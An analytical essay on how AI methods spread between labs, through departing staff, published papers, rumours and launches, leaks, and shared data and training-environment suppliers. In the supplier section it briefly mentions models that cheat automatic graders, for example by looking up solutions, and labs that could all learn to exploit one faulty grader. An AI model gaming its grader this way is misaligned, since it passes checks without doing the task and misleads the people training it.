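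Researchers who leave a frontier lab can't improvise a data centre in the same way. They have to rent chips, find a rich investor or join a company that already has enough compute. Departing staff are therefore more likely to strengthen a large existing rival than to create a new one at the frontier, and the chip industry's history offers little evidence on how well hiring them works for such a rival. Meta had the compute to use what its recruits knew, while few of the struggling chip makers had comparable resources. Staff moves should shorten leads most between labs with similar amounts of compute, and least where the leader's advantage is compute.

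## What published research still gives away

AI labs used to share their inventions mainly through papers, whereas chip makers shared theirs through patents and licences. Until a few years ago, a rival could learn much of what a leading lab knew about language models by reading published papers.

Google's 2017 paper on the transformer described the design in full, including the sizes of its layers and the settings of its training runs, and Google released code as well. Three years later Brown and colleagues were nearly as open about GPT-3, although OpenAI did not release its weights. For eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, they listed the number of layers, the width, the batch size (how much text the model reads before each adjustment) and the learning rate (how big the adjustments are). The list is detailed enough to reveal an apparent misprint, a width of 5,140 for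 a model whose 40 attention heads of 128 numbers each make 5,120. The appendices covered how the team filtered web pages and how much compute it used.

### Copying GPT-3

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises a 2022 study by Ben Cottier of how long it took to copy GPT-3. DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, within 7 months. But even with so much of the recipe public, Meta published the first successful deliberate replication, OPT-175B, only after 23 months. Cottier counted a model as a replication if its makers trained the same architecture from scratch and came within 2% of the original's performance on the same benchmarks.

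| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including trial runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These are rough figures. The cost of GPT-3's final run, for example, could plausibly have been anywhere from $5 million to $33 million.

Compute was the main obstacle for most groups that wanted to copy GPT-3, followed by expertise. Cottier estimates that compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries on a typical project. The raw training text cost well under a million dollars, and most of the necessary ideas were public. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but could not get enough chips and stopped at a model with 20 billion parameters. By 2022, better chips had made replication much cheaper, and others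 had released software for training across many chips. A lab that could not afford to copy GPT-3 in 2020 might therefore have managed it two years later without any leaks.

Meta's researchers also shared some knowledge that usually stays tacit. With *OPT* (2022), they released their code and a logbook of the infrastructure problems they ran into during training.

Cottier thinks the richest labs, DeepMind and Google, already had the chips, data and engineers to build something like GPT-3, but had not realised how useful such a model would be or how predictably it would improve with size. He guesses that GPT-3's release brought forward their work on larger language models by about six months, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 months. DeepMind had already started on Gopher's predecessors when GPT-3 was released, but one of Gopher's authors told Cottier that GPT-3 gave the lab an extra push to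 scale up.

If Cottier is right, publication mainly showed OpenAI's strongest rivals which direction to pursue. This is some of the best evidence that published research correlates labs' searches, although it rests on one episode and much guesswork. However, the nine similar models Cottier found that were released before OPT-175B all changed something, such as the size, the vocabulary or the main language.

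A detailed paper also speeds up copying less than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. AlphaFold2 needed far less compute than GPT-3, so academics with enough chips and a rough idea of the method were faster than people trying to copy GPT-3 who had its settings but not the chips to use them.

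### What the leading labs stopped publishing

In 2022 Cottier thought it 70% likely that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models. OpenAI did so the next year. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer that learned from public and licensed data and then from human feedback. It leaves out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the compute, the dataset construction and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons.

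It did reveal that it could predict some of GPT-4's abilities from much smaller models. The researchers trained a series of models with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute or less, and fitted a curve to their losses:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, and a similar method predicted its success rate on most of a set of programming problems. OpenAI plotted the results with GPT-4's compute set to 1, so readers could see the shape of the curve but not how much compute GPT-4 had used.

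The GPT-4 Technical Report did not give rivals enough detail to build the model, but it showed them that scaling still worked and that a lab could forecast the result of an expensive training run from cheap ones. Such forecasts make a large run much less risky. As with GPT-3, OpenAI encouraged rivals to go in the same direction, but this time they had to work out the method themselves.

Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules. Nolan cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the lab had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or weaknesses in Google's products. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten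 AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing research.

Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published its Gopher paper nine months sooner than it did, a longer delay than the six-month embargo, and that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper four months sooner. The embargo is about as long as the shortest non-competes that DeepMind reportedly uses, so rivals may be able to read a paper and hire its author at around the same time. The internal reviews probably matter more, since they can stop a paper from ever coming out, but outsiders cannot count the papers they block.

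The new embargo reportedly covers generative AI, so it is more likely to hold back improvements to models like Gemini than work like AlphaFold. Those improvements are what other frontier labs most want to read about. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the chief executive of the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that a project as important as AlphaFold might not be released so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold is not the best example, though, because a method for predicting protein structures would do little to help a competing chatbot.

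In 2026 the labs also tried to control what other people say about their models. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a significant say over what independent testers publish because they worried about trade secrets. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports that DeepMind employees in London have complained about legally binding limits on what they can say in public. Neither report shows that a lab has changed its rules on research papers again.

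A California law, however, has slightly increased disclosure. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. The summaries must cover the sources and types of data, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have posted theirs. A rival probably learns little from them, since it already knows that everyone trains on the web, and the valuable knowledge is how a lab selects and cleans the text.

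### Transparent to whom?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the latest edition, published in December 2025. AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* gives individual companies' scores. The 2024 scores below are calculated from the changes reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

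| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 |

Some of the fall is due to a harder test, since the researchers rewrote the questions for 2025 and demanded more useful answers. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%. But Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding things they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

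The index is a poor guide to what rivals can learn. DeepSeek scored lower than OpenAI, but other labs can learn far more about building a model from DeepSeek's papers than from OpenAI's. Most of the questions cover topics such as the sources of the data, the conditions of the people who label it, and how customers use the product. These matter a great deal to the public but much less to competitors. Competitors would care more about the questions on basic model information, such as size and architecture, on which Google, OpenAI and xAI scored zero.

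The leading companies also disclose similar things. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic scored on all but two of the disclosure questions on which OpenAI scored. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking, and the researchers suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. If so, this shared incentive could explain the similarity without any company copying another's policy.

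Open-weight developers have secrets too. In August 2026 Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Some of these developers still describe their other methods in enough detail for anyone to use them.

### Two methods from DeepSeek

DeepSeek described multi-head latent attention in May 2024. It reduces the memory a model needs while it writes.

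A language model writes one token, or fragment of a word, at a time, and looks back over the earlier tokens before each new one. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, called a key and a value. The model uses the key to determine whether the token is relevant, and the value holds the information it uses if so. Each layer has many attention heads, units that look back in parallel, and the model stores a separate key and value for each head.

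DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and each key or value would contain 128 numbers. Storing them all would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Instead, the model compresses its representation of the token into 512 numbers and stores those, plus 64 more that carry information about the token's position. It can reconstruct each head's keys and values from the compressed version. The model learns both steps during training, so it also learns which information it can do without.

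| What the model stores | Numbers per token in each layer | Memory for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A key and value for every head | 32,768 | 400 GB |
| Eight pairs, which the heads share | 2,048 | 25 GB |
| DeepSeek's compressed version | 576 | 7 GB |

The last column assumes 61 layers and two bytes per number. The middle row is the fairer comparison because many developers had already adopted shared pairs by 2024. DeepSeek's method uses about 70% less memory than shared pairs, so a company can serve more customers on the same chips or let them work with longer documents.

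DeepSeek's other widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. When a model attempts a task, the training program has to decide whether the attempt was better or worse than expected. The usual method had been to train a second network, often as large as the first, to predict the score. GRPO does without the second network. The model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each attempt with the group's average:

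advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the two successful attempts. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

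Other developers have said publicly that they use these methods. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, uses multi-head latent attention and a design close to DeepSeek-V3's, but with half as many attention heads. Mistral trained its reasoning model Magistral with a modified GRPO that discards groups in which every attempt earned the same score. Z.ai later borrowed Moonshot's type of summary layer.

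DeepSeek published the training method GRPO in February 2024, but it became famous only in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with it. Cottier noticed something similar with GPT-3, where publicity about what the model could do sped up imitation more than anything else. Rivals can overlook a published method for a year, so the publication date may be a bad starting point for measuring how fast ideas spread.

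The R1 paper also has a section on what did not work. DeepSeek tried scoring each step of the model's reasoning and searching through possible solutions as AlphaGo searches through moves, but had trouble with both. Like a recruit's memory of failed experiments, this section can save other labs time, but it may also lead them all to avoid the same ideas. DeepSeek added that its failures did not prove the ideas were hopeless.

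### Do the closed labs use them?

Outsiders mostly can't tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google uses DeepSeek's methods in its best models, because customers see only the text the models produce. If a lab cut its prices for long documents, it might have adopted multi-head latent attention, but it could also have better chips or a smaller model.

Indirect evidence suggests that the large labs at least study what the followers publish. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that DeepSeek had made advances that Meta hoped to use in its own systems. Epoch AI assumes that the large labs still follow the academic literature and can copy smaller labs as easily as smaller labs copy them.

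OpenAI gave one direct look at its designs in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. They handle long documents with YaRN, a technique outside researchers published in 2023, so OpenAI does borrow from the open literature. But the models have eight shared pairs of keys and values in each layer, as in the middle row of the table, even though DeepSeek's alternative had been public for over a year. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's closed models, because a company has good reason to leave its best methods out of a model it gives away, and a conventional design is easier for other people to run.

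A closed lab could provide better evidence by releasing the weights of an older flagship model, which would let outsiders compare its architecture with published techniques. Even a match might not mean the lab borrowed the technique, since OpenAI, for example, could have invented something like multi-head latent attention before DeepSeek published it and never mentioned it.

### Reading without publishing

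In Kokotajlo's toy model, a lab that keeps its ideas secret can still use the ones other labs publish, but those labs may stop publishing too. If seven labs each find five useful ideas a month and all publish them, each has 35 new ideas to use. If one lab stops publishing, it still has 35, but the other six have only 30. That advantage gives every lab an incentive to stop, and if all seven do, each has only the five ideas it found itself.

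Leading labs may also get more out of a published idea than the lab that invented it. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. A lab with more compute can test more published methods to see whether they still work in much larger models. Some methods, including the transformer, also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Even if a method cuts every lab's costs by the same percentage, the leader can still buy the same multiple of its rivals' compute.

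Epoch AI suggests that labs with little compute have more reason to try unusual methods that might save a lot of it. A lab that spends far more on each training run loses more if the run fails, so it may prefer proven methods. If so, the followers try some of the riskier ideas, and the leaders can wait to see what works. The field as a whole would then be trying a wider range of methods than the leaders' own research shows, and this would help the leaders stay ahead. But the followers have not made most of the big discoveries. Epoch AI notes that the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

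The supply of open research is not guaranteed either. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next generation of models closed, at least at first. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving toward closed models. Baidu did the opposite and opened ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example. A lab that is behind gains customers and attention by publishing, but it has more to lose from helping rivals as it nears the frontier.

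Secrecy may also make it harder for a lab to recruit, as Zeki's researchers suspect it did at DeepMind. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who came before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products. DeepMind's staff changes partly fit this explanation, since the lab lost staff in language models, which the embargo affects most, and gained staff in robotics and in machine learning for science. However, rivals were also offering the most money for work on language models.

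The success of OpenAI and Anthropic is the main reason to doubt that secrecy hurts a lab much. Both keep their training methods secret, yet both have grown much faster than DeepMind and hired many people who left it. Few of those people can have moved mainly to publish how they train large models. A ban on papers may hurt most at a lab like DeepMind, which hired many of its researchers by promising them something closer to a university.

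## What rumours, leaks and product launches reveal

A lab that has stopped publishing its methods still has to launch products, and its staff still talk. Rivals may learn little about a method this way, but they can learn that it works, which helps them decide where to spend their money. Epoch AI uses the term "four minute mile" effect for what happens when one lab makes a breakthrough and others, realising they can do it too, work hard to reproduce it. The name refers to Roger Bannister, who in May 1954 became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes. John Landy beat Bannister's time within seven weeks, but he had already come within about two seconds of four minutes, so it is hard to say how much Bannister's example helped him. It is similarly hard to say how much one AI lab's breakthrough helps rivals that may already have been close to it.

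### Why it helps to know that a method works

Suppose a lab is considering a project that costs $100 million and would earn $400 million if it succeeded. The lab thinks there is a 10% chance that the method can work at all and, if it can, a 50% chance that its own team could master it. The project would earn $20 million on average, so the lab turns it down. Then the lab hears a rumour that a rival has succeeded. If such a rumour is twice as likely to circulate when the method works as when it doesn't, the 10% rises to about 18% and the average earnings to $36 million, which is still too little. But if the rival launches a product that plainly uses the method, the average earnings rise to $200 million. The lab now goes ahead, although it knows no more about how to make the method work.

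Knowing that a method works also keeps a lab going after failures. Suppose a lab could try a method in ten ways and thinks there is a 20% chance that one of them works. After five failures, the sixth attempt has only about a 2% chance of success, and the lab would probably stop. If the lab knew that one of the ten worked, the sixth attempt would have a 20% chance.

DeepSeek's first attempts at a reasoning model failed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes early experiments on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves as their answers grew longer and got no better at competition maths. The team moved to larger models and succeeded. The paper does not date the failures, so we can't tell whether OpenAI's success with o1 encouraged the team to persist.

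### From Q* to R1

The first public hint of OpenAI's work on reasoning came in November 2023. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) described a project called Q*, which some people at the company thought could be a breakthrough. An unnamed source said that, given vast computing resources, the model could solve maths problems at a grade-school level, which had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters could not verify the claim. It also reported that staff had warned the board about the discovery in a letter, but Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* says the board never received one. Many people believe Q* grew into o1.

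Kellogg (2025), in *What's R1 & Everything Else?*, gives most of the later dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Reuters reports on Q* |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI launches a preview of o1 |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview of R1 |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI launches the full o1 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its weights and a paper |
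| 25 January 2025 | A university team in Hong Kong reproduces R1's results |
| February 2025 | Anthropic launches its first reasoning model |

DeepSeek's November preview performed about as well as OpenAI's, according to *Reasoning Revealed*. The finished R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a hard American maths exam, compared with 79.2% for the full o1. DeepSeek therefore matched o1 about four months after first seeing it. The Hong Kong team needed only five days once R1's method was public, but its job was much easier because it used a small model.

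Launch dates may be a poor guide to when a lab learned to do something. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, Anthropic spent most of the next five months on something other than working out the basic method. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so Anthropic would still have been more than two weeks behind.

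### Rumour, product and earlier work

Rivals could learn from the Q* report that OpenAI was putting a lot of compute into mathematical reasoning and liked the results. Reuters also mentioned a team, formed from groups working on code and maths, that was exploring how to make existing models reason better. The report did not describe a method, but outsiders guessed from the name that it combined Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning, with A*, a well-known search algorithm. The general direction was already public, since Google DeepMind was talking in 2023 about combining AlphaGo's methods with its Gemini models.

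Almost ten months passed between the Q* report and o1's launch, and no rival released a model like o1 in that time. Several did so in the five months after the launch. This suggests that the launch mattered more than the rumour, but a lab that started work because of the rumour might also have finished around then.

The launch revealed much more. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Charts showed o1's maths scores rising steadily with more training and more time to think. The post also included sample chains of thought, in which the model broke problems into steps and corrected its mistakes. Rivals now knew the general kind of training, what the model's output should look like, and that more compute would improve performance. They still didn't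 know which tasks OpenAI had used or how it had scored the model's attempts.

OpenAI hid o1's full chains of thought from customers and showed them a summary, partly for "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, takes this to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train on the reasoning. *Gemini Thinks Faster* points out that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google, which followed OpenAI, all let users read their models' reasoning.

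DeepSeek also had much of its own work to build on. It had published GRPO seven months before o1, and the researcher who proposed GRPO had also introduced simple rules for scoring answers to maths problems. In training R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, DeepSeek rewarded only correct final answers and the right format. This raised the model's score on the maths exam from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek therefore didn't need OpenAI's algorithm, though o1 may have given it the confidence to use its own on a much larger scale.

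DeepSeek might have developed a reasoning model without OpenAI's example. In another experiment, it applied reinforcement learning to a small maths model from Alibaba. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, before o1 existed, so it could not have learned to reason from o1's answers. After DeepSeek's training, it solved 22.3% of the exam problems, while Alibaba's own version for users solved 7.9%. The paper doesn't make clear whether DeepSeek also ran the experiment before o1 came out. If it did, it had the beginnings of a reasoning model before OpenAI released one.

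### Wrong guesses about o1

Knowing that a method works can still lead a rival to try the wrong approach. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to reproduce o1 that began on the day of its launch. Over the next four weeks, the team trained a model to score each step of an argument and built branching trees of possible steps. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) set out a roadmap to o1 that gave a central place to search, as in AlphaGo, and to frequent intermediate rewards.

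These were sensible guesses. OpenAI had published research in 2023 that found scoring each step worked better than scoring only the answer. Its launch post for o1 also reported that the model's maths score rose from 74% to 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts at each problem.

DeepSeek tried step-by-step scoring and tree search, and dropped both. It struggled to define a single step of general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. A model trained to score well with another model also learns to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. Tree search was difficult because text can continue in vastly more ways than a game of chess. When DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, it sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also struggled to train a network to judge unfinished answers, while a similar network for judging board positions had been central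 to AlphaGo's success. Moonshot released a reasoning model in the same week as R1, also without tree search or step-by-step scoring.

OpenAI has not published o1's training method, so guesses about it may have been partly right. But R1 shows that a lab could match o1 without the guessed methods, so any lab that spent the autumn of 2024 on tree search may have lost several months.

Wrong guesses can help the field because they lead people to try different things. Qin and colleagues came up with training a model on entire explorations of a problem, including the mistakes and corrections. With only 327 examples, this beat training on clean solutions by about 8 points on a standard maths test. The launch of o1 made labs' goals more alike, and R1's paper later did the same for their methods. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek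 AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1.

### Rebuilding AlphaFold2 from a conference talk

AlphaFold2 shows how much a good team can do with a partial description. The program predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind presented it in late 2020 at the conference of CASP14, a protein structure prediction contest, but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021.

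*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five advances that DeepMind described at the conference. For example, AlphaFold2 read the sequences of related proteins directly instead of a statistical summary of them, and it passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of the distances within the protein. The team, in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, tried many combinations of the five ideas and then added one of its own. Its program, RoseTTAFold, worked on the sequence, the distances and the three-dimensional positions together, whereas AlphaFold2 worked out the positions last.

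RoseTTAFold was public by June 2021, a month before DeepMind published its AlphaFold2 paper. Epoch AI estimated from a chart that it scored about 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold2. It used perhaps half as much compute in training. Once it had looked up related proteins, it needed about ten minutes on one graphics card to predict a typical protein's structure, while DeepMind had reported using several cards for days.

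Baker said "Our work is really based on their advances", according to GeekWire. But his laboratory had the next best method after AlphaFold2 at CASP14, so it was unusually well placed to use DeepMind's hints. Even though DeepMind had disclosed much more than OpenAI did with o1, Baker's team still fell short of AlphaFold2's accuracy. Baek and colleagues suggest that weaker hardware and differences in design could explain the gap.

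### Conversations between rivals

Researchers can also ask one another. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) found that engineers at competing American steel mills regularly traded know-how and expected help in return. He explains that much specialised know-how is unpublished and takes a long time to develop, and that the people most likely to have it often work for a rival that makes similar products.

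There is little evidence of how gossip spreads ideas between AI labs. The press article reprinted in Law in Action, which described rival researchers sharing houses, also reports that people Mark Zuckerberg tried to recruit compared gossip in private and weighed Meta's chances of winning the AI race. A recruiting drive may therefore spread news even among people who turn the job down. Aschenbrenner's account of loose talk at parties also suggests that news spreads informally. But none of these accounts traces a particular idea from a conversation to a rival's model. CASP14 is a much better documented case of knowledge spreading at a conference, but DeepMind chose what to reveal there. People are also more likely to remember rumours that turned out to be true, which makes gossip seem more reliable than it is.

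### Accidental disclosures

Labs sometimes publish things by mistake. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic included the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, in a public software release. Other developers copied it before Anthropic could take it down. The code showed how the program instructs the model, gives it tools and manages its memory, which would help a company building a competing agent. It did not contain the model's weights or show how Anthropic trained the model.

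The code also contained features that Anthropic had not launched. These may have influenced rivals' plans more than the rest of the code did, because they showed what Anthropic was investing in before anyone knew whether customers would want it, and such information can start a cascade.

DeepSeek made a different mistake in January 2025, when it left a database open on the internet. The security company Wiz found more than a million log entries in it, including users' conversations and secret keys. A rival could have learned from the logs what people were asking DeepSeek's models, but little about how DeepSeek trained R1. A thief might have used the keys to get further into DeepSeek's systems. There is no public evidence that a rival lab gained anything from either mistake.

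### How soon rivals used to find out

Long before modern AI, companies learned of one another's plans fairly quickly. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms showing that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and that within about a year of a new product or process appearing, they knew in detail how it worked. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds longer delays, 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology, but it measures diffusion by citations, which appear only after someone has built on an idea and published the result.

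DeepSeek matched o1 in about a third of the time that the firms Mansfield studied took to learn how a rival's product worked. The two times measure different things, though, because DeepSeek may have matched o1 without knowing how OpenAI trained it.

The figure for development decisions matters more for whether labs explore the same research directions. If a product takes three years to develop, a rival that hears of the decision after 12 to 18 months can start similar work before the first company knows whether the product will work. An AI lab may go from decision to launch in less than a year. At the pace Mansfield found, its rivals would usually see the product before they heard about the plan, so they could copy a success but not join in while the outcome was uncertain. Gossip has to travel much faster than it did in 1985 to correlate AI labs' early choices. The Q* report, which came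 almost ten months before o1, suggests that it sometimes does.

Early news also saves time. Epoch AI points out that a lab that understood a rival's new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which might take three months. A lab that believed the rumours about the model could have started training sooner.

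## What passes through shared data suppliers and rival models' outputs

A lab has to order training data before training a model on it, so a company that supplies several labs may learn of their plans long before the products appear. Suppliers are therefore one of the few channels through which a rival could learn of a plan early enough to change what it works on. Distillation, or training on the outputs of a rival's model, happens later because that model must exist first.

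### What the suppliers sell

Data suppliers used to hire people mainly to label images and text. They now also recruit doctors, lawyers and scientists, who grade a model's answers and write answers for it to imitate. Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters report, puts the price of one expert annotation at up to $100.

Suppliers also build environments, which are practice software for training AI agents by reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at labs and environment startups, give a copy of Excel as an example. The model might have to make a table of revenue by region from raw data, and an automatic grader compares the result with a reference solution. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks.

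The research firm SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that sell environments. It says a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

Many labs use the same data suppliers. One of the largest is Mercor, which took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines.

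### How one lab's order can help another

Suppose a lab wants its model to get better at spreadsheets and hires a supplier that also works for its rivals.

1. The lab tells the supplier which tasks it wants and what a good answer contains. Even one task can be revealing. Palazzolo, in *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI’s Business Model?*, used a question that OpenAI had put to scores of biology PhDs to explain how the company was improving its reasoning models. The question asked for a survey of laboratory methods for measuring how DNA variants affect gene activity.
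2. The supplier finds out what the lab's model can't yet do. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that are hard for the model but that it already solves at least 2–3% of the time. To hit that range, somebody has to measure where the model fails.
3. The contractors read the instructions too. If they later work on a rival's project, they will remember what the first lab cared about, though there is little public evidence of how often this happens.
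4. The supplier gets better at building this kind of environment. Models find ways to cheat a grader, such as looking up the solution in a later version of the code, and one founder said that it takes "many many iterations" to check for this. The supplier keeps that skill after the job ends.
5. The supplier sells the same environment, or a similar one, to a second lab. Even if it never names the first customer, the offer suggests that somebody wanted it.

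Mercor has done similar work for many labs. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that the company's first big project was deep research, in which an agent searches many sources and writes a report, and that the company grew by working with all of the frontier labs. He adds that environments began in those labs and are now spreading to companies that build applications. Foody describes a type of product and does not disclose any customer's confidential instructions.

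The labs might have ordered the same things anyway, because office work is valuable and often easy to grade. The evidence of influence would be stronger if a lab had started a project because a supplier offered it something a rival had commissioned, but no such case is public.

Shared products can also spread mistakes. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and that a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4%. If five labs bought the same environment and its grader was faulty, their models could all learn to exploit that fault.

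### What exclusivity costs

Suppliers sell the same environments to several labs. A lab can pay for exclusive use instead, and two founders independently told Barber and Denain that this costs four to five times as much. A supplier that otherwise expected four or five buyers would charge roughly that much, although bargaining power probably affects the price too.

Exclusive access to a task raises a lab's total cost by a smaller percentage than it raises the task's price, because the lab also pays for compute. The environment company Mechanize estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on compute for each task they train on. If a task costs $500 without exclusivity and $2,250 with it, the total rises from $2,900 to $4,650, or by 60%. A lab that thinks a task will give it a real advantage may find this worth paying.

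The contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell exactly what they forbid. An exclusive deal presumably stops the supplier from reselling the same environment, but it is much harder to stop it from using what it learned to build a different spreadsheet program for a rival. Some labs have brought more of this work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

Labs that can't afford environments may fall further behind. Prime Intellect, which runs an open collection of environments, warns that startups are selling mostly to a few large closed labs, which could entrench those labs' lead. If so, suppliers make the leading labs more alike while widening their lead over everyone else.

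### Why customers left Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a leading data supplier, for a 49% stake. The stake carried no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). But Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*, reports that Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, would stay on the company's board after joining Meta.

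Scale's customers often gave it proprietary data and prototype products. Five people told Reuters that Meta's competitors now worried about exposing their research priorities and plans. Google, Scale's largest customer, had paid it about $150 million in 2024 and planned to pay about $200 million in 2025. Within days of the news, Google was planning to leave and had talked to several of Scale's rivals. Microsoft and xAI were also reportedly pulling back.

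OpenAI had other reasons to leave Scale. Its finance chief first said it would keep working with Scale, but days later the company confirmed it was phasing the work out. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the phase-out had begun before Meta's investment, because OpenAI needed more specialised expertise. Google had also been trying to use more suppliers for over a year.

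Google's willingness to move so much work so quickly is good evidence that it thought a supplier could reveal its plans. This doesn't show that Meta learned anything from Scale about its rivals, and no such case is publicly known.

The labs kept sharing suppliers after leaving Scale. Handshake, another data company, said demand for its services tripled overnight, and OpenAI was already relying more on Mercor. Leaving Scale closed one route by which information might have reached Meta, but the other labs could still learn about one another through their new suppliers.

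Suppliers' employees also change jobs. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor and a former employee, Eugene Ling. According to Sacra's *Scale sues Mercor over customer playbook*, Scale alleges that Ling downloaded more than 100 customer-strategy and other proprietary documents before joining Mercor. Such documents might reveal what each lab was buying, even if they contained none of the data.

### The breach at Mercor

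Hackers broke into Mercor in March 2026 by planting malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects software to AI models. Mercor confirmed the breach, which may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

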